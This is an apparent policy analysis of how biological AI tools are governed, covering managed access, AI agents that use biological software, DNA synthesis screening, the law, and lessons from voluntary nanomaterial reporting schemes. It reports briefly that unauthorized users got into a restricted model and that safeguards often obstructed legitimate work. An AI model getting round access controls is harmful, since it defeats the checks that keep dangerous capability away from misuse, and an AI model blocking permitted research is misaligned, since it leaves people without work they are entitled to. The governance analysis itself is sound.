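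Some developers already offer hosted access to a model while limiting the release of its weights. Anyone can use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download its weights. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, hosted the full model and released a smaller one openly for academic research. Both arrangements also protect a commercial product, so a university group with nothing to sell might not do the same.

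Cost is a serious obstacle to managed access for academic groups. A laboratory can post its model on a public site and move on, whereas a hosted service needs servers, identity checks and someone to answer emails for years. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow managed access procedures. This may be their most useful recommendation, because it gives laboratories a reason to take part.

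Strict access criteria could exclude legitimate scientists at small institutions or in poorer countries. Carter and Butchello's two central principles are that access should be equitable and that it should depend on risk. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, has faced the same problem while building managed access into its own AI system for pandemic preparedness. It wants to define clear, objective criteria in advance so that responsible users anywhere can qualify.

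Others have proposed variations on this approach. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three levels of identity checks, inspired by the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow. It argues that developers should check the user because software cannot yet predict biological function reliably enough to judge which requests are dangerous. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares NTI's framework with a proposal in *Science* to govern biological data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), an expert discussing a RAND biosecurity roadmap also favoured tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse, while supporting large projects to produce data for curing diseases.

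Controls on data would help only with future models, and managed access cannot retrieve tools that are already public. Even a well-resourced company can struggle to keep a model restricted. Teran mentions reports that unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with strong hacking abilities, within days of Anthropic announcing that only selected partners could use it.

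NTI's framework is voluntary guidance. RAND plans another voluntary aid, a calculator that would let developers estimate a tool's risk from its characteristics and release plans. It would suggest safeguards but not certify that a tool is safe.

### AI agents that use biological tools

Managed access assumes that a person asks to use a tool, but increasingly the user may be an AI agent, a system built on a general-purpose model that can plan, run software and carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, published a brief on the subject on 31 July 2026.

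*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) identifies two main risks. The first is that agents could supply much of the specialist knowledge needed to choose, operate and interpret many biological tools, so less skilled people could use them. The second is that agents could help experts combine tools and achieve things that neither the experts nor the tools could manage alone. A developer that tested only the chatbot or only the biological tool might not find it especially worrying, and so miss what the two could do together.

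The Forum recommends testing agents and tools in combination, and monitoring the programs and data an agent uses as well as its conversations. For riskier work, developers could restrict access, keep logs and require human review. The Forum cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual biological tools would be insufficient alone. It therefore wants coordinated safeguards across AI models, biological tools and DNA synthesis.

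These are recommendations from companies to one another, and many begin with "may" or "could". The companies can influence agents by changing their own models, but the Forum acknowledges that they are not positioned to monitor biological tools in general. Agents built on openly released models would also be outside their control.

Some companies already seem cautious. Experts told Teran that efforts to connect language models with external biological tools had paused, possibly because of policies at Anthropic and OpenAI, and her interviews suggested that safeguards often obstructed legitimate work. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, only to approved partners. A large company can vet customers in this way, but university groups that release protein models usually don't have customers.

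### DNA synthesis screening

The protein designers place much of their trust in a different checkpoint, DNA synthesis screening. To test a new protein, a laboratory usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a company, which screens the order and the customer before shipping. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, by the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, explains that companies can use these checks to stop dangerous orders and report suspicious customers to the police. The group counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security.

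Screening of gene synthesis orders is largely voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. This is the industry's own figure, and it covers capacity rather than the share of orders screened. A company that screens carefully spends money and may lose customers to one that does not. The 2024 promise by 186 scientists to buy only from companies that screen helps offset this disadvantage, but they are a small part of the market.

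Some signatories wanted to go further. In January 2024 David Baker, director of the Institute for Protein Design, and the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed collecting all synthetic gene sequences in repositories that officials would search only in an emergency (Institute for Protein Design, *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis*, 2024). These records could help investigators trace a dangerous sequence even if screening had failed to stop it.

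On 4 February 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741). It would require DNA companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities, replacing the voluntary framework. Teran notes analysts' concern that the bill relies on comparing orders with known sequences, which may not be enough as design tools improve.

In June 2026 leading figures from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a letter supporting compulsory DNA screening. WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026) still described the legislation as a bill, and Teran had written that spring that it was unclear whether Congress would advance it in the next 6 to 18 months. The companies' support is helpful, but it does not show that they would accept similar rules for AI models, because the bill's duties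 would fall on DNA suppliers.

### What the law requires

People who build or use biological AI tools are subject to ordinary law, including the laws against making biological weapons, but few rules apply to building or releasing the tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from an April 2026 hackathon, mapped 18 US and UK laws, policies and guidelines. It found them fragmented and mostly concerned with later stages, such as laboratory work. A hackathon paper carries limited authority, but a report from Harvard's Belfer Center also finds gaps in US policy and calls the current approach too reactive.

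A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ computing operations. The threshold for other models was 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that biological models have used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations, so the order would have covered only the largest. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

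California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times more than the largest biological models have used. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk and need stricter controls, although the European Commission can also designate smaller ones. A tool that only predicts protein structures is unlikely to count as general-purpose, and the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. The UK has no equivalent law and relies on voluntary agreements to test the most advanced models.

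Frontier-AI laws therefore cover almost no small specialised models. They do not require a university group to assess a specialised tool before posting it online. They can still affect how people use such tools, since the developer of a large general-purpose model may have to consider what that model can do with biological software.

Lowering the computing threshold would not be an easy remedy. GovAI says that computing power is a good guide to what a chatbot can do, but that how it relates to the capabilities of biological tools is an open question. Epoch AI thinks the quality and availability of data limit biological models more than computing power does. A law based on computing power could catch a large, harmless protein model while missing a small one trained on sensitive pathogen data.

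### The case for compulsory evaluation

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued in *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, 2024) that governments should evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures if the results justify them. They considered the 2024 commitments a necessary but insufficient first step. Their proposal covers advanced models trained on large amounts of biological data, or able to do significant things with such data, whether or not the developers have signed any commitments.

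The best argument for evaluating models before release is that an openly released model, unlike a faulty product, cannot be recalled once people have copied it. Voluntary evaluation also lets the person with the most to lose from delay decide whether to evaluate. A researcher whose career depends on publishing a widely used tool has little reason to look hard for a problem that might prevent its release.

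In a comment to the US AI Safety Institute, protein designers in the Rosetta Commons network wrote that empirical evidence on the actual risks of computational research was lacking (Rosetta Commons, 2025). They wanted governments to prioritize DNA synthesis, since a design must become a physical molecule before it can cause harm. They also asked that scientists be involved in any policy, because even non-binding guidance can change what researchers do. The comment was not an official position of the network.

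The lack of evidence is a good reason to avoid broad restrictions, but a weaker reason to avoid evaluation, since evaluation would produce some of the missing evidence. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers lack basic measurements of what biological models can do and how fast that is changing. Without such measurements, neither developers nor critics can show whether the tools are safe.

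Teran reports a more difficult objection from several experts, who told her that the field had concentrated on producing evaluations without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. If an evaluator found that a tool predicts some property of a virus 20% better than its predecessor, a regulator would still not know whether to permit the tool's release. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal depends on someone setting a limit on acceptable risk.

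Cost also matters because universities build most of the tools. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* summarises a workshop whose participants wanted to preserve the benefits of open research and examined gaps in determining who should be responsible for reducing the risks. If governments did the evaluations, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, laboratories would avoid much of the expense but not the delay.

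The burden could be fairly small if governments chose carefully which tools to cover. The Global Risk Index narrowed 1,131 tools to 57 for detailed assessment and found 13 of high concern. A government could start with a similar shortlist and exempt ordinary enzyme-design tools. It would need to keep looking for new tools and could not rely on developers to identify themselves. It would also need help from other governments, because the 57 tools came from 24 countries.

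## How far the nanomaterial result applies to biological AI tools

Few laws require anything of developers who release specialised biological AI tools, so the tools' safety depends largely on what developers do voluntarily. Defra and EPA also relied on volunteers in their nanomaterial reporting schemes. Legal scholars have cited that experience as a warning about AI in general, but none appears to have applied it to biological AI tools. Any conclusion about those tools is therefore an inference from nanomaterials, and its strength depends on how similar the two technologies are.

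### What legal scholars have concluded

Much of this scholarship comes from Arizona State University, where Gary Marchant has studied voluntary rules for several new technologies. In 2012, Kenneth Abbott, Marchant and Elizabeth Corley reviewed eleven nanotechnology programmes, including codes of conduct, a certification scheme and the NMSP. They found that many involved only shallow commitments, and that none did significant monitoring or gave companies strong incentives to comply.

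In 2020 the law journal *Jurimetrics* published case studies of nanotechnology and three other fields to judge how far, or under what conditions, soft law could govern AI (ASU News, *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law*, 2021). Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020) drew the case studies together in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance*. Diana Bowman, who wrote about nanotechnology in the same volume, concluded that the voluntary calls for data had "failed to achieve their objectives".

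Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, repeated her verdict. They thought international bodies had done more than national voluntary schemes to shape how governments and companies handled nanotechnology. The International Organization for Standardization had published 110 nanotechnology standards, and the OECD's testing programme had helped regulators develop common test methods.

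Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expected no comprehensive AI regulation for some time unless a disaster prompted it. He called soft law a second-best solution, but often the only one available. He thought its main weakness was that only the "good guys" comply. He proposed indirect enforcement, in which funders, journals, insurers and universities make compliance a condition of something a developer wants. Some insurers had already made risk management a condition of covering nanotechnology companies. He had suggested something similar for nanomaterials in *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Marchant, 2014), after finding participation in voluntary programmes disappointing. Insurers probably have less influence over university groups that give their software away, because such groups have no product sales to insure.

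Malloy (2012), in *Soft Law and Nanotechnology*, gives the most useful explanation of why the two schemes failed. He found their results "hardly surprising" because companies have strong reasons to keep safety information to themselves, and sometimes to avoid producing it. Many nanotechnology companies were also small start-ups without the money or expertise for safety work. But Malloy thought better design might have helped, since the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US research body with no regulatory powers, had obtained useful data by visiting companies individually and offering technical help. He also suggested that regulators may have to show that a voluntary approach has failed before they can win support for a compulsory one. France is a counterexample, because it committed to compulsory declarations without first running a scheme like the VRS.

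Other authors have drawn on nanotechnology more loosely. Dionne's study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, surveys nanotechnology regulation as a possible guide for AI. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for building incentives into voluntary AI programmes. Neither deals with specialised biological tools.

### Comparing the two cases

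| Feature | Nanomaterial schemes | Biological AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| What organisers ask for | Existing data, and new tests from a few volunteers | Evaluation, safeguards, restraint in releasing tools, and care in buying DNA |
| Whom they ask | Chemical companies, importers, start-ups and some laboratories | Mostly university groups, with a smaller number of companies |
| Commercial secrecy | A frequent worry for companies | Low for open tools, high for tools that drug companies keep in-house |
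| Counting the whole | No list existed; EPA built a rough one from two databases | Researchers can list published tools from papers and public repositories |
| Legal power in reserve | TSCA in the US; the UK would have needed new rules | Almost none for small specialised models |
| Gatekeepers | Customers, insurers and regulators, none of whom required participation | Funders, journals and the websites that host models, few of which require safeguards |
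| Effect of a non-participant | Leaves a gap in the data | Can release a capability that others have withheld |

The first difference is in what organisers ask for. A company had finished its task once it filled in EPA's form, whereas a protein designer who signed the 2024 commitments promised to keep evaluating software for as long as they develop it. Malloy explains that such promises can weaken over time because people tend to interpret a general norm to fit a more specific one when the two conflict. He gives the example of an environmental manager whose company has adopted a vague principle about protecting workers, and who would have to delay a product launch to apply it strictly. A researcher who has promised to reduce "meaningful" risks but must publish code by a conference deadline is in a similar position.

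University groups, like nanotechnology start-ups, are unlikely to have anyone whose job is to assess misuse. But a scientist's career depends on publication and a good reputation among peers, whereas a chemical company earns nothing from publishing its data. Malloy also thought that people in companies might be reluctant to accept norms proposed by a regulator, because the two sides are often adversaries. This resistance should be weaker for the 2024 commitments, because scientists wrote them themselves.

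Secrecy was a serious obstacle to nanomaterial reporting, partly because companies wanted to avoid publicity. Abbott and colleagues report that some feared attention from regulators, activists and the media, and that others did not want to identify their products as nanotechnology. Developers of biological AI tools might be just as unwilling to have a tool publicly listed as dangerous. Open tools involve fewer trade secrets, but a published evaluation showing which tool is best at a worrying task could help someone choose it. A scheme for these tools would therefore need confidential channels too, though mainly to protect the public.

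The clearest advantage of biological AI tools over nanomaterials is that their developers are easier to count. EPA had no good list of companies to approach, whereas developers of AI tools usually put their names and email addresses on a paper. An organiser could contact most developers of published tools by starting from the lists that Epoch AI or the Global Risk Index has already compiled.

EPA had legal power under TSCA to compel nanomaterial companies to report, but hardly any law gives a regulator similar power over small specialised AI models. A government would have to pass a new law before it could threaten to compel developers to report.

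Governments have some influence through research grants. Universities build most of the tools, so funders can reach developers more easily than Defra could reach paint manufacturers. Journals and model-hosting sites could also refuse work that lacks a risk assessment. Funders, journals and hosting sites are the main reason to hope that a voluntary scheme could do better this time, but they would have to start using their influence.

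The last row of the table matters most for safety. A participation rate that would be excellent for a reporting scheme could be too low for a promise of restraint. If 90% of nanomaterial companies had reported, the silence of the rest would not have made the reported data less useful. But when several groups can build equivalent tools, restraint works only if all of them withhold a dangerous one. If each group independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of groups. That is 59% for five groups and 35% for ten. Real tools are rarely exact substitutes, and groups influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

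### Four predictions

Developers who volunteer will probably differ from those who do not. Companies that joined the 33/50 Program were already cutting their releases faster than others, and about half of the materials reported to the NMSP came from one laboratory supplier. For biological AI tools, the direction of the difference is uncertain. The largest emitters were the most likely to join 33/50, and the more capable biological models have tended to have more safeguards, so a scheme might attract the developers who matter most. But a developer who suspects a problem has the most to lose by investigating it.

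Researchers could test this prediction by comparing tools that future signatories released before March 2024 with tools of similar capability from other groups. If both sets of developers discussed misuse equally often, the signatories were not unusually careful. Counting formal safeguards would be a poor test because few tools have any.

Developers will also share existing information more readily than they will run new tests. Thirty-one companies sent data to the NMSP, but only four agreed to discuss testing. Epoch AI similarly found public code for 58% of biological models but a documented risk assessment for only 2.5%. That comparison exaggerates the reluctance to test, since scientists publish code for reasons unrelated to safety and many tools need no assessment. Evaluating software should also cost far less than a toxicity study, unless checking a model's predictions requires laboratory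 experiments. The prediction would be wrong if developers published evaluations for most new high-concern tools without any legal or funding requirement. The High Production Volume Challenge shows that voluntary testing on that scale is possible, although EPA had threatened to order tests in that case.

The organisers of a voluntary scheme will not know its coverage unless someone outside it counts the tools. Defra, EPA and the organisers of the 2024 commitments all started without a list of everyone eligible. This prediction is nearly certain, so its coming true would be weak evidence that the nanomaterial analogy is sound. Organisers could avoid the coverage problem by publishing a credible count of eligible developers along with their sign-up figures.

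The most serious prediction is that years will pass between a poor result and a rule. EPA took more than eight years, and the UK never created a register of its own. Slow government explains part of the delay, since Canada was also slow and had no voluntary programme. In *Regulating nanomaterials to life, not death* (2011), Environmental Defense Fund complained that the US was "essentially no closer" than in 2004 to having basic information, such as at what stage of a nanomaterial's life people were most likely to encounter it.

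In *Settling into the midstream*, Bosso (2016) reviewed a decade of research on governing nanotechnology and found that new materials were entering a system of old statutes and fixed bureaucratic routines. He thought fundamental reform was unlikely without a perceived crisis, and Marchant thought much the same about AI. Epoch AI first reported a low count of safeguards in 2025. A delay from then as long as EPA's would put the first compulsory reports on biological tools in 2033 or 2034.

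That date is only illustrative and could easily be wrong. AI attracts far more political attention than nanomaterials did, and a serious incident could shorten the process to months. If a binding duty to evaluate specialised biological tools were in force by 2028 without such an incident, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. France moved quickly on nanomaterials, so such a duty is possible.

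### The case against the analogy

The evidence consists of two schemes, or three with Australia's, and they were not independent. All dealt with the same technology in the same few years, and EPA planned its programme with the experience of other countries in mind. A single cause peculiar to nanomaterials, such as the difficulty of defining them, could account for every poor result, in which case the three schemes together would be little better evidence than one.

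The nanomaterial schemes asked companies to report information such as toxicity data, and the response may be a poor guide to whether a scientist will order DNA from a reputable supplier. Voluntary rules can succeed when they ask people to do what is easy and what their colleagues expect. The protein designers' promise about DNA is very easy to keep because, according to industry figures, companies that screen appear to hold most of the world's gene synthesis capacity already.

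Nanotechnology itself provides some evidence for this. Dorbeck-Jung studied voluntary rules for handling nanomaterials in Dutch workplaces and found that social pressure and a strong culture of responsibility encouraged employers to use the rules. Protein designers may feel similar pressure because they are a fairly close community with shared software and regular conferences. Dorbeck-Jung also warned that provisional exposure benchmarks could give employers false certainty and discourage further precautions. Signing a list of commitments could have the same effect on a laboratory.

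The best counterexample is the voluntary safety scheme for genetically modified food, a controversial new technology. Since the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has invited developers to submit safety data before they sell a new product. In January 2001 the FDA proposed making this compulsory, but it never finalised the rule. Marchant and colleagues nevertheless report that every company introducing such foods has gone through the consultation. The FDA extended the process to gene-edited foods in 2024.

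The FDA's voluntary scheme worked, but under unusually favourable conditions that biological AI tools do not yet meet. Companies probably feared that they would lose the trust of regulators and the public if they skipped the consultation, and legal scholars whom Marchant and colleagues cite call the process "voluntary in name, but virtually compelled in fact". Only a few large companies could afford to bring a modified crop to market, so it would have been obvious if one had not taken part. A university group that posts a model online has no equivalent reason to consult anyone, and hundreds of other groups post models too.

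Another objection is that the failure of the nanomaterial schemes may not have mattered much. Marchant and colleagues write that both the risks and the benefits of nanotechnology were exaggerated, and that there is no evidence of a wave of disease among workers who make nanomaterials. If so, the record shows that governments lacked information, but not that anyone suffered for it. Disease could still appear later, as mesothelioma, the cancer associated with asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure. Still, nobody has demonstrated a large harm from the missing reports.

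### The case for the analogy

Companies stayed silent because participating took time, brought no reward and could reveal something unwelcome, while staying out had no consequences. The same reasons apply to a developer deciding whether to evaluate a biological AI tool. Malloy's observation that companies may avoid producing safety information applies at least as well here, because a laboratory can skip an evaluation without breaking any rule.

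Abbott and colleagues found the same lack of monitoring and incentives in programmes run by industry, campaign groups and international bodies as in the two government schemes. The Nano Risk Framework, which the chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund wrote together, had been downloaded about 10,000 times by March 2011, yet there was little public information about whether companies applied it. The 2024 commitments have also attracted public interest, with little evidence that they are being used.

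The response to mandatory testing is more telling. After EPA began requiring a 90-day inhalation study of each new carbon nanotube product, twelve companies formed the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon in March 2010. By April 2011 they had proposed jointly testing a representative set of materials, which would reduce each company's costs while still giving EPA data. Only four companies had volunteered for testing under the NMSP. The technology and the cost of a study had hardly changed in a year or two. The main change was that each company would now have to pay for its own study if it did nothing.

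This evidence supports applying the result to evaluation and testing, where the incentives in the two fields are most alike. It gives much weaker support for applying the result to simple promises, such as buying screened DNA. The nanomaterial record is probably too pessimistic about counting biological AI tools, since published tools are easier to find than factories. It may be too optimistic about restraint, because one developer's decision can undo the caution of the others.

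### A worked example: a voluntary register

A government that wanted to give developers one more chance to volunteer before compelling them could open a register of biological AI tools whose capabilities might be misused, leaving out tools such as ordinary enzyme designers. The example below starts from the 367 tools that the Global Risk Index shortlisted. Its percentages and dates are illustrative.

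| Part of the scheme | Setting in the example | Recorded failure that it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Published count of the whole | An independent group lists every tool in scope and updates the list twice a year | Defra had no count, and EPA built one only after its deadline |
| Decision on scope | The independent group decides, and developers can appeal | Under the 2017 US rule, companies judge for themselves whether a property is novel |
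| Short form | Ten questions, with "nobody has tested this" as a permitted answer and blanks forbidden | Blank fields on Defra's form could mean no data or data withheld |
| Deadlines | 12 months and 24 months after opening | The UK scheme had no interim deadline and went months without a new submission |
| Participation threshold | 50% of listed tools at the first deadline and 80% at the second | Neither Defra nor EPA said how many submissions would be enough |
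| Compulsion | A law passed in advance takes effect if the scheme misses a threshold | EPA took more than eight years to replace its programme with compulsory reports |
| Funder and journal condition | No final grant payment or publication without a registration number | Companies that ignored the UK scheme lost nothing |
| Free evaluation | A government laboratory tests the tools of highest concern | Only four companies agreed to discuss new tests under the NMSP |

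How the organisers measure participation could decide whether the law takes effect. Suppose the register holds 200 tools after 12 months, and 150 of them are on the independent list of 367. Dividing 200 by 367 gives 54%, which would pass the first threshold. But the other 50 registered tools are missing from the list, so the true total must be higher than 367. The right measure is the share of listed tools that registered, which is 150 ÷ 367, or 41%. By that measure, the scheme would miss its threshold and reporting would become compulsory.

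The same figures give an estimated total of 200 × 367 ÷ 150, or about 489 tools. This is the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. It assumes that tools on the list are as likely to be registered as tools missing from it. That assumption needs checking, because obscure tools are probably less likely to appear on either the list or the register, in which case 489 is too low. For the measure to be reliable, the independent group would have to compile its list without looking at the register.

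The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the French register offers some guidance. Declaring was compulsory, yet probably no more than half of the organisations concerned met the first deadline. A voluntary scheme required to reach 80% after one year would almost certainly fail, and developers who expected it to fail would have little reason to take part. A lower first threshold would give them a target they can reach.

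A register could cover 80% of tools overall while missing all 13 in the Global Risk Index's category of highest concern. The law should therefore also take effect if any tool in that category remains unregistered at the second deadline. One developer's refusal could then make registration compulsory for everyone, which is unfair, but the others would only have to fill in a ten-question form. A government could also limit the compulsory duty to tools in the highest category.

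The order of the steps matters as much as the numbers. EPA had no draft rule ready when its programme closed. In this example, the legislature debates the duty first, while there is time to correct it, and the voluntary period tests the form and definitions. Good participation would suspend the law. Hansen and Tickner proposed a simpler scheme for nanomaterials, which would make reporting compulsory after three years at the latest and avoid arguments about counting. But the threshold rewards developers collectively for taking part, so they have a reason to press one another to register.

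Journals could press individual researchers to register their tools, as medical editors did with clinical trials. The main difficulty is timing, because researchers often post a model and a draft paper online months before submitting to a journal, and a check at submission would come too late to influence the release. Journals could instead refuse a paper if its authors had released the tool before registering it. Funders could apply the same rule to grants, and hosting sites could ask for a registration number when a developer uploads a model.

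Free testing is modelled on the workplace visits that Malloy described. Such help takes a lot of staff time and reaches few organisations, which would be a serious drawback for hundreds of tools but manageable for the 13 of highest concern. The laboratory would report detailed results to the developer and the government, and the public register would record only that an evaluation had taken place. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluators, much as they had to trust Defra's account of its confidential submissions. A second laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests as a partial check.

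Such a scheme could also become too burdensome, as the regulation of genetically modified crops shows. Marchant and colleagues report that the direct regulatory costs of a new crop exceed $35 million, and that this burden has ended most academic, humanitarian and small-company projects. Three successive US administrations have ordered agencies to simplify the rules, but the changes have been minor. A register for biological AI tools should therefore stay short, exempt tools that pose little risk, and expire after a fixed period unless legislators renew it.

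Registration would tell the government which tools exist and whether anyone has tested them, which is roughly what Defra and EPA wanted to know about nanomaterials. It would not by itself stop anyone from releasing a dangerous tool. Preventing a release would need a further power, such as the one the EU used to ban nanomaterials from cosmetics. A legal duty to register would also bind only developers within the jurisdiction that passed it, whereas journals and hosting sites can apply their conditions to authors anywhere.
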